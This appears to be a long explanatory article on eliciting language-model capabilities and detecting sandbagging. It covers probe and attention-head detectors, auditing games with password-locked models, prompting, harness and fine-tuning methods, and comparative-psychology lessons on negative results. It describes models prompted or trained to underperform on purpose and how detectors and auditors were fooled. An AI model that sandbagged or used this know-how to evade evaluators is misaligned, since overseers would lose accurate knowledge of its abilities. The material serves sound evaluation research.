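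A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. To train one, Bloom and Cooney's colleagues told a model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person and recorded its activity as it processed true and false statements. The probe learned to tell the honest condition from the dishonest one. The researchers then applied it while the model took a test.

This worked very well when a small model sandbagged on simple questions. In a harder test, Llama-3.3-70B had to find hidden text in a computer system, and telling it to sandbag cut its success rate from 46 to 26 per cent. The best version of the probe caught 88 per cent of the sandbagging transcripts, though from a small sample (15 of 17), and wrongly flagged 2 per cent of the honest ones.

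Even with a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, most of the probe's alarms can be wrong if sandbagging is rare. If it occurs in 100 of 10,000 test runs, the probe would flag 88 of those and 198 of the other 9,900, so fewer than a third of its alarms would be correct.

It is also unclear what the probe detects. It sometimes responded to the idea of error, as when a model mentioned a file that someone had "incorrectly redacted". One commenter objected that in these experiments the probe might just be detecting the prompt's instruction to sandbag. Bloom replied that it more likely tracks something like an intention to say false things, but agreed that the evidence was not strong. Models trained to sandbag are a better test because their prompts need not mention sandbagging. Probes did worse on most of these models, though the results varied.

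Niyigaba and colleagues studied how attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, work together in four models. The models answered 400 questions honestly and then with an incentive to answer wrongly. In all four models, heads that normally varied together became less connected during sandbagging, whichever of four methods the team used to group them. Rewording the honest prompt changed the connections less. When the team switched off the heads that had lost the most connections, the sandbagging models recovered some of their lost performance, while honest accuracy fell by at most 1.25 percentage points.

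That result suggests the changes are involved in the underperformance and are not just a by-product of a different prompt. But the team found the relevant heads by comparing honest and dishonest answers from the same model, and a tester who suspects sandbagging may have no answers known to be honest.

### The auditing games

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew which model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues removed that advantage in their 2025 auditing games. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which ones were sandbagging and on which tests. The tests covered reasoning, programming, hacking, science and noughts and crosses. The blue team could compare each model with Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model that they knew was not sandbagging.

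Each sandbagging model had a password that raised its score by at least 10 percentage points on at least one test, which proved that it was underperforming. The honest models could not score more than 5 points below the models the red team had made them from. The red team also gave some models harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives, to test whether these would cause false alarms.

In an easy practice game, the blue team caught one of the two sandbagging models and accused no honest ones. The main game was harder. In its first phase, the team had 160 hours of work in total to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. In the second, it had another 80 hours and could also train the models. The table shows how likely the team thought it was that each model was sandbagging.

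| Model | Truth | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on hacking only | 93% | 49% |

The blue team judged one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. It would have judged three correctly by calling them all honest. The team probably exaggerated its confidence, because winning required it to rate every sandbagging model at 90 per cent or more. Even so, after the first phase it was more suspicious of each of the three honest models than of Cedar, one of the two that were sandbagging.

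The most informative false alarm was Yew, a copy of the honest comparison model with extra layers that did nothing except make it look bigger. The blue team expected a model of that size to be more capable, so it mistook ordinary weaknesses, such as repeating commands that had already failed, for signs of deceit. An automated reviewer made a similar mistake when it flagged Baobab's score of 49.9 per cent on science questions as suspiciously close to half.

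Changing the prompt also misled the team. They had assumed that a new prompt would raise a sandbagging model's score more than an honest model's, but some honest models improved more than Cedar did, even with unrelated prompts such as Bible verses. If a model scores higher with a new prompt, the earlier test understated its performance, but the increase doesn't show why.

Asking the models directly didn't help either, because the sandbagging models were no more likely to confess than the honest ones. In *Did you lie?* (2026), an ordinary Llama-3.1-8B falsely confessed in response to 6 of 11 questions about sandbagging. A confession is therefore poor evidence unless the tester knows how often honest models confess.

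Probes were the best method of the first phase. They gave Cedar high scores on many tests, but the team didn't trust the probes enough to act on those scores. The probes also reacted to double negatives, and the team had no good way to correct for that. They failed altogether on Oak.

In the second phase, the team exposed Cedar by training it on a single correct answer. This training would also have revealed Oak's hacking ability, but the team ran out of time to try it on the hacking test. The training also raised the scores of some honest models, including Baobab's by 10 points in science, which kept the team suspicious of Baobab.

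### From built sandbaggers to unprompted ones

The games involved only one blue team, and the red team had made both sandbagging models in the main game from Llama-3.3-70B, so the results can't establish a general detection rate. A more basic problem is that researchers trained the models to sandbag. Cedar and Oak learned when to do badly as a habit, and may have had no goal in failing.

Which methods work depends heavily on how researchers induce sandbagging. Adding noise roughly doubled the scores of models instructed to sandbag but barely helped those trained to do it, and probes were also less accurate on the trained models. A method that works on both kinds of model might still fail on one that came to sandbag without anyone intending it.

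Unprompted sandbagging could be easier to catch because a model with no trained-in habit would have to work out when to fail and by how much, and it might do so in writing. It could also be harder to catch if the model recognised attempts to bring out its ability and resisted them. Researchers have no confirmed case from a real evaluation to test either possibility on.

Such a model would also have no password, so testers would have no simple way to check what it could do. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers focus for now on getting full performance out of a model instead of trying to prove that it is sandbagging. If that succeeds, the score is accurate whether the model had been failing on purpose or the tester had given it a poor prompt.

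## Ways to draw out a capacity and what each one adds

*Elicitation* means bringing out a capacity a model already has. Testers usually start with clearer instructions. If the model still fails, they can change the answer format, add worked examples, collect many answers, allow more thinking time, provide tools or better software, or fine-tune the model. Any of these can raise a score, but each can also give the model something it lacked.

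In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) say that a model has a capability if some "reasonable" prompt brings it out, and they don't count prompts that effectively provide the capability. Their example is translating single French words into English. A model that succeeds when asked to imitate a professional translator must have known the words, but one that succeeds when the prompt contains a French–English dictionary may only have looked them up.

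### Clearer instructions

An instruction can tell the model what the task is, how complete the answer should be or what to do when it is unsure. For instance, GPT-4 got every story about a social blunder right once researchers asked it which answer was more likely.

Taylor and colleagues report that changing the prompt also brought out some hidden ability in the auditing games, raising the hacking score of Oak, one of the sandbagging models, by 8 percentage points. Oak's password, which the blue team didn't have, raised the score by 13 points, so the prompt may have recovered more than half of what Oak was hiding. But the team tried many prompts and couldn't repeat each one often enough to be confident of the results, so part of the gain may be luck.

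Oak's password was the indentation of the list of available tools. The model did its best when the list was indented by two spaces and did badly when it was indented by the usual four. A change of indentation can't teach a model to hack, so Oak must already have had the ability. It is harder to be sure of this when an ordinary instruction improves a model's performance, because the instruction may supply part of the method. "Give every move" adds nothing to a model's knowledge of the Tower of Hanoi, but "move the smallest disk on every other turn" gives away much of the solution.

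### A different answer format

Models often do better on a test of grammar when the tester compares the probabilities they assign to two sentences instead of asking which is correct. The best-known evidence is *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024), which tested 13 models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), none of them trained beyond pretraining. When asked directly for a judgment, models from two of the five families, Pythia and OLMo, did little better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Overall, the gap between the two methods was smaller for larger models. A test that requires an explicit judgment can therefore make small models look further behind large ones in grammar than they are. In a related experiment, Hu and Frank tested versions of one OLMo model, saved during training,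 on predicting the last word of a passage. The ability appeared earlier in training when they read the probabilities directly.

The models Hu and Frank tested are now old, and testers can't use this method on a model whose developer doesn't reveal its probabilities. A more recent technique is *prefilling*, in which the tester writes the beginning of the model's reply. Niyigaba and colleagues tried it in 2026 on models they had told to underperform. It raised Qwen3-32B's score on the MMLU benchmark from 27 to 68 per cent, but lowered GPT-OSS-20B's from 47 to 42 per cent.

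A new format can also make a model look more able than it is, especially if it narrows the choice of answers. Hu and Frank used puzzles such as this: a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat, so how much does the coat cost? The tempting answer is $3, and the correct one is $1.50. When only these two kinds of answer were compared, small models slightly favoured the correct one. But the same models much preferred other answers that were neither correct nor tempting. They would rarely have solved the puzzles if they had to write their own answers, so a good score on the two-way choice is weak evidence that they could reason about the prices.

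### Worked examples

Language models caught up with people on nested sentences once they were given a few worked examples. To get the verbs right in "The keys that the guard whom the mayors trust carries are rusty," a reader has to match "trust" with "mayors", "carries" with "guard" and "are" with "keys". Millière and Rathkopf credit the result to Andrew Lampinen's 2023 reply to a 2022 study by Lakretz and colleagues. With the examples, the models could handle even deeper nesting than the people had faced. The examples might have taught the models something about the pattern, but in the original study only the people received training, which might equally have taught them something. Lampinen's comparison was therefore fairer in either case.

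Worked examples have had mixed effects on newer models. Niyigaba and colleagues told models to underperform, then put five worked MMLU questions in the prompt. Qwen3-32B's MMLU score rose from 27 to 73 per cent, and its score on ARC-Challenge, a separate test of school science, rose from 18 to 87 per cent with the same examples. Five questions from another test can't teach a model that much science, so Qwen must already have known most of the answers.

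The same method, giving worked examples, lowered Mistral-24B's MMLU score from 24 to 16 per cent. Mistral had the knowledge, because it averaged 68 per cent after fine-tuning on a small number of correct answers. A failure after worked examples can therefore still be a failure of elicitation.

Examples are more likely to supply an ability when the task follows a simple rule. If every answer in a number puzzle is the previous number plus seven, a few examples reveal the rule. Examples from a different task, as with ARC-Challenge, are less likely to supply the ability.

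### Repeated sampling

Because software usually picks a model's tokens partly at random, the same question can get different answers. If each attempt has a probability p of being right and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of k attempts is right is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

DeepSeek-R1 solves the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi in 18 per cent of attempts, so ten attempts would include at least one full solution about 86 per cent of the time.

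Repeated sampling can also make guessing look like ability. Ten blind guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 94 per cent of the time, and a tester who uses the answer key to pick it out is supplying the knowledge. This problem doesn't arise with the Tower of Hanoi, because a random series of moves would almost never solve it. On multiple-choice tests, the tester can instead score the model's most frequent answer, which can be selected without the answer key.

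### More thinking time

Writing out its reasoning lets a model do more processing before it answers. Millière and Rathkopf cite a theoretical result that transformers, the usual design for language models, can't solve many problems that require a sequence of steps if they have to answer immediately.

Results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, show how much thinking time can matter. The player gets no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score compares the number of actions the player needs with the number that humans need. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5 per cent at low reasoning effort and 62.7 per cent at the maximum.

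More effort didn't always help. Astra scored 35.2 per cent with the effort setting at "none", twice its score at "low". The run at "low" also cost more than the one at maximum effort ($38,166 against $26,098), perhaps because a model that plans less makes more moves. So a low effort setting doesn't guarantee less computation over a whole task.

These scores come from ARC Prize's standard harness. Astra scored 98.0 per cent at low effort and 98.6 per cent at the maximum with a second harness that let it keep more of its earlier reasoning. The gain from extra thinking was therefore less than one point, compared with 45 points on the standard harness.

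Thinking time adds no outside information, because the model writes all the extra text itself, but it can change what the test measures. A model with enough tokens may solve a puzzle by checking every possibility, which shows that it can search systematically but not that it can see the solution quickly. Similarly, a test meant to measure mental arithmetic no longer does so if the model can write out its working.

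### Tools and harness

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI had found that a model's memory affects its ARC-AGI-3 score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two problems GPT-5.6 Sol had with the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn. It also began deleting the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters.

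OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and summarised material instead of deleting it. The model's score on the benchmark's public tasks rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote about a sixth as much. It also solved all six levels of a game where no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI has an interest in its models scoring well, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later showed a large gain from a similar change.

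Frontier models scored under 1 per cent when ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March 2026. The table compares four OpenAI models released shortly before the launch or since, and separates the effect of newer models from the effect of better software. GPT-5.5's score is from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6.2 Astra's 100 per cent is from ARC Prize's *Results*. Its score on the standard harness is an ARC Prize figure that Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026.

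| Model | Standard harness | Harness adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% (13.3% on public tasks) | 38.3% (public tasks only) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

In the standard column, newer models score higher, with a gain of about 70 points from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. Across the rows, the harness added 25 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, 37 for GPT-6 Astra and 30 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The last two gains might have been larger if the scale didn't stop at 100.

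The 92-point difference between GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent and GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 per cent combines the gains from a newer model and a different harness. When both models use the standard harness, the difference is 55 points. Changing Astra's harness adds the other 37. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* stresses that the same weights produced both of Astra's scores, but its headline overstates the harness's role, since the newer model accounts for more of the improvement.

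Whether the adapted harness reveals an ability or supplies one depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. The harness contains no information about the games and mostly gives the model its own thoughts back. If the aim is to test whether the model can learn a new game, poor memory is an auxiliary factor and the adapted harness gives the better estimate. But the standard harness requires the model to decide what to write down for later, and ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should be able to do this. On that view, the adapted harness does part of the task for the model. ARC Prize now reports both scores.

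ARC Prize also tested Astra with software that let it write and run programs. In one maze game with guards, the model wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize describes these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that the people it tested had no such help. Because Astra wrote the programs itself, its success is still better evidence of its own ability than if the testers had provided a finished maze solver.

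Whether to allow simpler tools also depends on the purpose of the test. Webb and his co-authors argue that models fail letter puzzles with a scrambled alphabet because they count poorly. If they are right, letting a model count with Python, a programming language, makes the puzzles a better measure of analogy, but it would invalidate a test of counting.

### Fine-tuning and password-locked models

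Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that no known prompt elicits, but it can also teach new ones. Greenblatt and colleagues tested how well fine-tuning reveals hidden abilities by applying it to password-locked models.

For programming, the researchers started with a capable model with about 7 billion parameters. They trained it to answer well when the prompt began and ended with "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Many of the other prompts contained irrelevant sentences, such as "I bought a dog from the pet store", so that only the right password would work. The researchers could then try to recover the model's ability without the password and compare the result with its score with the password.

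Greenblatt and colleagues did this for programming, competition mathematics, finding faults in code and MMLU's multiple-choice questions. On the first three tasks, which require long answers, fine-tuning on one good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred examples. They suggest that a single-letter answer gives the model less to learn from than a full solution and is easier to memorise.

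Fine-tuning also restored abilities that the examples didn't cover. When the researchers locked one model's mathematics and programming abilities behind passwords, training on examples from either subject improved both, even when the passwords differed. Programming examples are unlikely to teach competition mathematics, so this is strong evidence that the training revealed abilities the model already had.

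The quality of the examples limited the results. When the examples came from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models outperformed Llama but often stayed well below their own best. Greenblatt and colleagues think this weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3 for dangerous abilities, because Anthropic had fine-tuned the model on answers from an earlier Claude. Testers will face this problem more often as models surpass the people who write the examples.

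If testers lack good examples but can recognise a right answer, they can use reinforcement learning. In one version, the locked model attempted 640 problems in each round, and the researchers trained it on the 64 best attempts. After 50 rounds it had recovered most of its ability in programming and finding faults. The method worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a very weak model and produced too few correct solutions to learn from.

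Password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that hide or fail to use an ability for other reasons. Greenblatt and colleagues trained some small models to hide an ability from the start, instead of adding the lock later, and found that unlocking the models took two to four times as many examples. They expect ordinary under-elicitation to require more examples too, because the right behaviour may be less prominent in a model that was never specially trained in it.

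### Where prompting worked and where it failed

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) introduced a second kind of locked model, called "circuit-broken", whose training disrupts its internal activity when the password is missing. Niyigaba and colleagues later tried several elicitation methods on both kinds, using Mistral models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without the password.

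| Model | Prefilled reply | Five examples in the prompt | Fine-tuning of all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password-locked, base | 57.0 | 57.8 | 28.2 |
| Password-locked, instruction-trained | 50.3 | 51.4 | 17.8 |
| Circuit-broken, base | 60.8 | 26.8 | 58.4 |
| Circuit-broken, instruction-trained | 25.4 | 28.1 | 29.4 |

For the password-locked models, either putting examples in the prompt or prefilling the start of the reply was enough to draw out the capacity. For the circuit-broken base model, prefilling worked but examples did not. Neither did much for the instruction-trained version of that model, and ordinary fine-tuning helped only slightly more. A method that also changed the activity of selected attention heads raised the instruction-trained version's score to 39 per cent.

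Fine-tuning did surprisingly badly on the password-locked models, although it had worked well for Greenblatt and colleagues. The number of examples may explain the difference. Niyigaba and colleagues tested on multiple-choice questions and mention training with as few as four or sixteen examples, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred for questions of this kind. The results also varied greatly from run to run. Testers therefore can't assume that fine-tuning will bring out at least as much as a good prompt, especially with few examples.

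Training on other subjects can fail too. In the auditing games, Cedar, which sandbagged on many tests, improved on most of them after training on one. Oak sandbagged only on hacking, and training it on examples from other subjects did not reveal the sandbagging. Training the models not to refuse raised neither model's score.

### A control for teaching

Training a model on examples of the task makes success more likely, but makes it harder to rule out that the training taught the ability. A tester can check by giving the same training to a control model known to lack the ability. Suppose the suspect model and the control both score 30 per cent before training, and afterwards the suspect scores 70 and the control 35. The training seems to have taught the control about 5 points' worth, so most of the suspect's gain probably comes from ability it already had. If the control also reached 70,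 teaching might explain the suspect's whole gain.

The blue team in the auditing games used a similar comparison. For each test, they took one transcript in which a stronger model from the Claude Opus family solved a problem that was hard for the model under investigation. They trained the weaker model repeatedly on that transcript and kept the version that scored best. They could do the same with Llama-3.1-8B, which they knew was not sandbagging.

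Llama improved by 10 percentage points on one part of a reasoning test after training on a single example from it. But it improved just as much after training on a single programming example, which contained no answers to the reasoning questions. Some of its gain must therefore have come from ability it wasn't using, or from learning how to present an answer. If a control model also has unused ability, subtracting its gain from that of a model suspected of sandbagging will understate how much ability the suspected model already had.

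In noughts and crosses, training more clearly taught the models something new. The opponent always made the same replies, so a model could win every game by copying the moves in the example. Training raised most models' scores, including those of honest models, to nearly 100 per cent. An observer who trained only the sandbagging model might have mistaken its copying for a hidden ability.

Oak is an example of how one training run can do both. Training on a single hacking example would have raised its score by about 35 points, but its password had raised it by only 13, so at least 20 points of the gain went beyond what the password unlocked. The training may have taught the model something new or brought out ability that went unused even with the password. Choosing the best-scoring version probably also inflated the gain somewhat by chance.

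The comparison also assumes that both models learn at the same rate. A larger model may learn more from the same example, and a smaller control would then understate the effect of teaching. The ideal control would match the model under investigation in everything except the ability, but such a model is hard to make. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for instance, kept most of its hacking ability after Moonshot removed security-related data from its training.

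Another approach is to keep the model and change the examples. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their locked models on answers from the weak model that the locked models had been imitating. These answers could not teach them to do better, but accuracy still rose slightly on two of the four tasks, so the extra training must have partly unlocked the models. Good examples produced much larger gains, but this control can't show how much of those gains came from revealing an existing ability and how much from teaching a new one. For programming, the small number of examples is evidence that the ability was already there, because one solved problem contains far too little to teach a model to program.

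## When to conclude that a capacity is absent

Some other prompt, tool or training run might still work, however many methods a tester has tried. Concluding that a model lacks an ability therefore requires deciding how much failure is enough evidence. Comparative psychologists, who compare the abilities of different species, were arguing about this long before language models existed.

### Macphail's null hypothesis

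Macphail (1987) argued in *The comparative psychology of intelligence* that no experiment had yet shown a difference in intelligence between any two nonhuman vertebrate species. When rats solve a problem and pigeons fail it, the pigeons may care less about the reward, see the stimuli less clearly or find the response harder to make. Macphail called such influences *contextual variables*, and they correspond to auxiliary factors in tests of language models. He thought researchers had not ruled them out in any reported case, so he proposed the *null hypothesis* that all nonhuman vertebrates are equally intelligent. He treated humans as different because only they master grammar.

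This implies that a frog is as intelligent as a monkey, and most commentators disliked it. *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?* quotes one who called the hypothesis "the epitaph on the head stone of comparative cognition". But Macphail could point to many researchers who had denied an ability to a species too soon. In 1981, for example, Bond and colleagues reported that pigeons did worse than rats in a radial maze, where an animal looks for food at the ends of several arms and has to remember which arms it has already visited. They blamed poor spatial memory, but Macphail advised waiting for more evidence. In 1985, Roberts and Van Veldhuizen made fairly small changes to the maze and the training, and their pigeons did as well as Bond's rats.

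If those pigeons had failed too, Macphail could have kept blaming other contextual variables. *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, a largely sympathetic article, concedes that it may be impossible to disprove the hypothesis, because researchers can never be sure that every condition suits every species. Macphail replied that such excuses were logically possible, but that in practice later experiments had usually made the reported differences disappear. He also accepted the difference between humans and other animals, because he could not think of a contextual variable that an experimenter could change to teach a dolphin calculus.

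His position can therefore be tested to some extent, but it requires strong evidence to accept a difference in intelligence and very little to accept equality. One commentator, H. B. Barlow, objected that a difference nobody has demonstrated may still exist. Similarly, a tester who can't rule out every auxiliary factor behind a language model's failure has reason to be unsure whether the model has the ability, but that uncertainty is not evidence that it does.

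### Varying the conditions

Bitterman (1975), in *The Comparative Analysis of Learning*, proposed testing each species at several levels of hunger to see whether a result depends on hunger.

His example came from rats rewarded on only some training trials. When the rewards stop, these rats usually keep responding for longer than rats that were rewarded every time. African mouthbreeders, a kind of fish, showed the opposite pattern both when they were moderately hungry and when they were very hungry, so a difference in hunger is unlikely to explain why they behaved unlike rats. Researchers can vary the attractiveness of the reward or the effort of the response in the same way.

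The drawback is the number of experiments, since six variables with four levels each already produce 4,096 combinations. Bitterman suggested testing only a sample of them and relying partly on what researchers know about related species. If goldfish and pigeons have both failed to show an effect in extensive tests, researchers need less testing to conclude that turtles lack it too. Similarly, if a larger language model has failed a task under thorough testing, a smaller model from the same family probably needs less testing.

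Bitterman also wanted the effect to appear under a wide range of conditions in the species that shows it. Extra training on a choice sometimes helps rats learn the reverse choice later, but more often it doesn't. Two experiments in which fish did not benefit were therefore weak evidence about fish. A language model's failure is similarly weak evidence if models that have the ability pass the test only with one particular prompt.

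Macphail accepted this method and complained that researchers rarely used it. It is a good answer to him when someone can name the variable that might have caused the failure, because an experimenter can then change that variable, but it can't rule out variables that nobody has thought of. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* adds that adapting a task to one species makes that species' failure harder to explain, while giving every species the same task may suit some better than others.

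The method is much more practical with language models than with fish because testers can run many copies of a model at once under different conditions. In an ordinary test, one trial also can't tire the model or teach it anything that affects the next trial.

### What a run of failures rules out

Even under a single set of conditions, a model that never succeeds in a test may have a small chance of success on each attempt. If that chance is p and the attempts are independent, the model fails all n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with n failures, statisticians set this probability to 5 per cent:

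(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a model fails all n runs of a test and n is large, a tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that its success rate is below about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 100 failures, the limit is about 3 per cent. After 25, the number of runs per puzzle size in Apple's study, it is about 11 per cent.

"95 per cent confidence" here means that if the model's true success rate were 3 per cent or more, a run of 100 failures would happen less than one time in twenty. It doesn't mean the model has a 95 per cent chance of lacking the ability. A model that succeeds on 2 per cent of attempts would fail 100 in a row about 13 per cent of the time.

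A success rate at the limit, just under 3 per cent, is still high enough that someone who made another 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 95 per cent of the time. To lower the limit to 0.1 per cent, a tester needs about 3,000 consecutive failures.

The calculation requires independent attempts. If the software always picks the most probable token, 100 runs of the same question should give the same answer and count as one observation. With some randomness, 100 failed runs put an upper limit on the model's success rate for that question, but not for others like it. Kimi K3's failure on 41 different tasks involving Chrome's JavaScript engine is more informative. If those tasks were a random sample of their kind, the model's success rate on such tasks would be below about 7 per cent.

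More importantly, the limit on the success rate applies only to the conditions the tester tried. A password-locked model could fail 3,000 times without its password, which would put its success rate below 0.1 per cent, and then solve the problem on the first attempt with the password. The calculation would still be correct for prompts without the password, but it would not apply to the prompt that worked. The earlier figure may also not apply once the model has a new tool or harness.

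Trying many prompts only partly helps to show that a capacity is absent. If a tester draws 100 prompts at random from a large collection, tries each once and gets no successes, the average success rate across the collection is probably below 3 per cent. But one prompt in a thousand might work every time, and a person who wanted the answer would search for that prompt instead of drawing at random. Spreading the attempts across conditions also weakens the evidence about each one. Ten failures under each of ten conditions are consistent with a success rate of up to 26 per cent under any one of them.

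### What a negative result needs

Repeated failures are only part of the evidence that a model lacks an ability. The tester also has to show that the tests included the conditions most likely to bring the ability out.

One safeguard is to set the elicitation budget in advance, including the methods, the number of attempts, the tokens and the staff time. Otherwise, testers can stop early if they expect failure or keep trying until the model succeeds by chance if they expect success. A stated budget also makes the conclusion easier to refute. If testers conclude that a model can't do a task even with 20 days of work and a given set of tools, another team can disprove this by succeeding within those limits.

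A small pilot study can show what budget is realistic. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* recommends one, along with a baseline score for comparison. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises testers who adjust a test as they go to record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. This guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

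The model should also pass easier tasks in the same format. Thomas used this approach in *Overcoming contextual variables, negative results, and Macphail's null hypothesis* with rats that had to choose the odd one out. Each rat had 300 problems with five trials each. The rats soon did better than chance on the second trial of a new problem, but never on the first. They evidently wanted the reward and could tell the stimuli apart, so Thomas concluded that they were learning which object was rewarded in each problem and had no general idea of oddness.

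Macphail objected that a contextual variable may affect a hard task without affecting an easy one. In a 1966 experiment, pigeons choosing between lit food trays were slightly worse at learning which colour was rewarded than pigeons choosing between lit keys. But when the experimenters repeatedly switched the rewarded colour, the tray group made far fewer errors. Macphail also suspected that Thomas's rats had ignored which object was the odd one out because learning about the particular objects worked well enough. He proposed giving only one trial per problem, so that only oddness would help.

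A model that solves the Tower of Hanoi with three disks has understood the rules and the answer format, but it has written out only seven moves. Its success doesn't show that it is willing to write out the 1,023 moves needed for ten disks. A better control would be an easy task of the same length, such as copying out a list of 1,023 moves.

Another sign that a tester has done enough is that further elicitation no longer raises the score. If three rounds produce 12, 19 and 20 per cent, the tester may be near the limit, whereas after 12, 19 and 27 per cent a fourth round may well raise the score further. This comparison is useless when every score is zero, so testers also need a measure of partial progress, such as the number of correct moves before the first error. A plateau is also only evidence about the kind of method the tester was using. Weeks of rewording prompts could leave a score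 unchanged until someone replaces the harness, which made a large difference on ARC-AGI-3.

Testers also have to check for refusal and sandbagging. They should count refusals separately and, where possible, use a version of the model without its safety filters. No current method can completely exclude sandbagging, so testers should report which checks they ran, such as training the model on a few correct answers, and how well those checks work on models known to sandbag.

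To show that people can do something models can't, testers need to give both equal help. A model should get worked examples if the people got practice, and a model that can write and run programs has an advantage over people who had no software. Equal help need not be identical. The International Network advises testers to score all answers the same way but to let the prompts differ when they want to know the best each model can do.

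### A claim that fell and one that held

The same experiments on goldfish led to two negative claims, one that failed and one that lasted. In 1942, Crespi cut the reward of one group of rats from 256 food pellets to 16. They slowed down and ran even more slowly than rats that had received 16 all along. In 1967, Lowes and Bitterman cut the reward of some goldfish from 40 worms to 4, and the fish kept swimming just as fast.

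From this and similar results, Bitterman concluded that goldfish do not react to a smaller reward the way rats do. He also drew the stronger conclusion that goldfish, unlike rats, can't form expectations. On his account, a rat learns to expect a large reward and is disappointed, while a fish only learns to respond to a stimulus in a certain way.

Bitterman's own later work overturned the claim about expectations. In one version of the experiment, reported in 1984, goldfish first saw horizontal lines on a red background and vertical lines on a green one. They then learned that red by itself brought food and green did not. Finally, they had to choose between the two lines on a black background. They learned faster when the rewarded line was the one they had seen with the rewarded colour. The fish must have linked the line to the colour, and Bitterman had regarded the ability to link stimuli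 as the basis of expectation.

Nobody had refuted the narrower claim by 1987, although researchers had tried pellets, live worms and liquid food, and had measured how quickly the fish started, swam and struck a target. Two reports described a rat-like reaction in goldfish, but Bitterman dismissed them and even Macphail thought their methods poor. Macphail still suspected that the test conditions were responsible, because rats don't always react either. For instance, they don't slow down in a runway when the experimenter replaces a strong sugar solution with a weak one.

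The claim that held meets several of the criteria well. The experimenters varied the reward and the response widely without finding the effect. The fish also passed an easier test in the same apparatus. Those that always got 40 worms swam faster than those that always got 4, so they could tell the rewards apart and cared about the difference.

The rejected claim rested on much of the same evidence, but it also assumed that an animal with expectations must react to a smaller reward. More experiments of the same kind would not have justified that assumption. Bitterman later suggested that goldfish don't recall the previous reward when a new trial begins. A language model could likewise score zero on a benchmark despite every attempt to raise its score, and still show the ability on a different test.

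Some negative claims about language models have failed for simpler reasons. For example, the claim that people handle deeply nested sentences better than models came from a comparison in which the two had unequal training. There is stronger evidence that Kimi K3 could not exploit Chrome's JavaScript engine. Other models solved about half of the tasks, so the tasks were possible, and Kimi K3 had completed a simulated network attack, so it could use hacking tools. But the result applies only to the model as the testers ran it, because someone with the weights could fine-tune it on solved examples and try again.

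### What official guidance asks for

The most formal requirement is in the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, those that could pose risks across society. Developers don't have to sign it. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's power to enforce the Act's rules on these models was due to begin in August 2026.

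Developers that sign the Code promise to use "at least state-of-the-art techniques" that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model. The Code gives sandbagging as an example of such deception. The methods it lists include more computing time, better tools, fine-tuning and prompt engineering. It defines "state of the art" as going beyond best practice, so the standard rises as methods improve.

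The Code also sets a minimum that is easier to apply. Testers must match the elicitation skills of people who might misuse the model, and use the tools that ordinary users are likely to have. They should get access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that lower the score. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most tests.

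Twenty days may not be enough to match a capable attacker. The Code's rules on protecting models from theft describe a serious non-state attacker as comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. The Code doesn't apply those figures to elicitation, but if the likely misuser were a group like that, a small team with one month would probably find less than that group could.

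METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, recommends testing a model with at least basic fine-tuning and the best available tools (METR, 2024). It describes these recommendations as informed guesses.

| Guidance | Amount of elicitation | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | At least state of the art, and enough to match likely misusers and expected use | Voluntary |
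| AI Security Institute | Try every prompting technique that could help, use suitable tools and fix serious failures | Some of its standards are still developing |
| METR | Ideally as much as possible | Not yet confirmed by experiment in 2024 |
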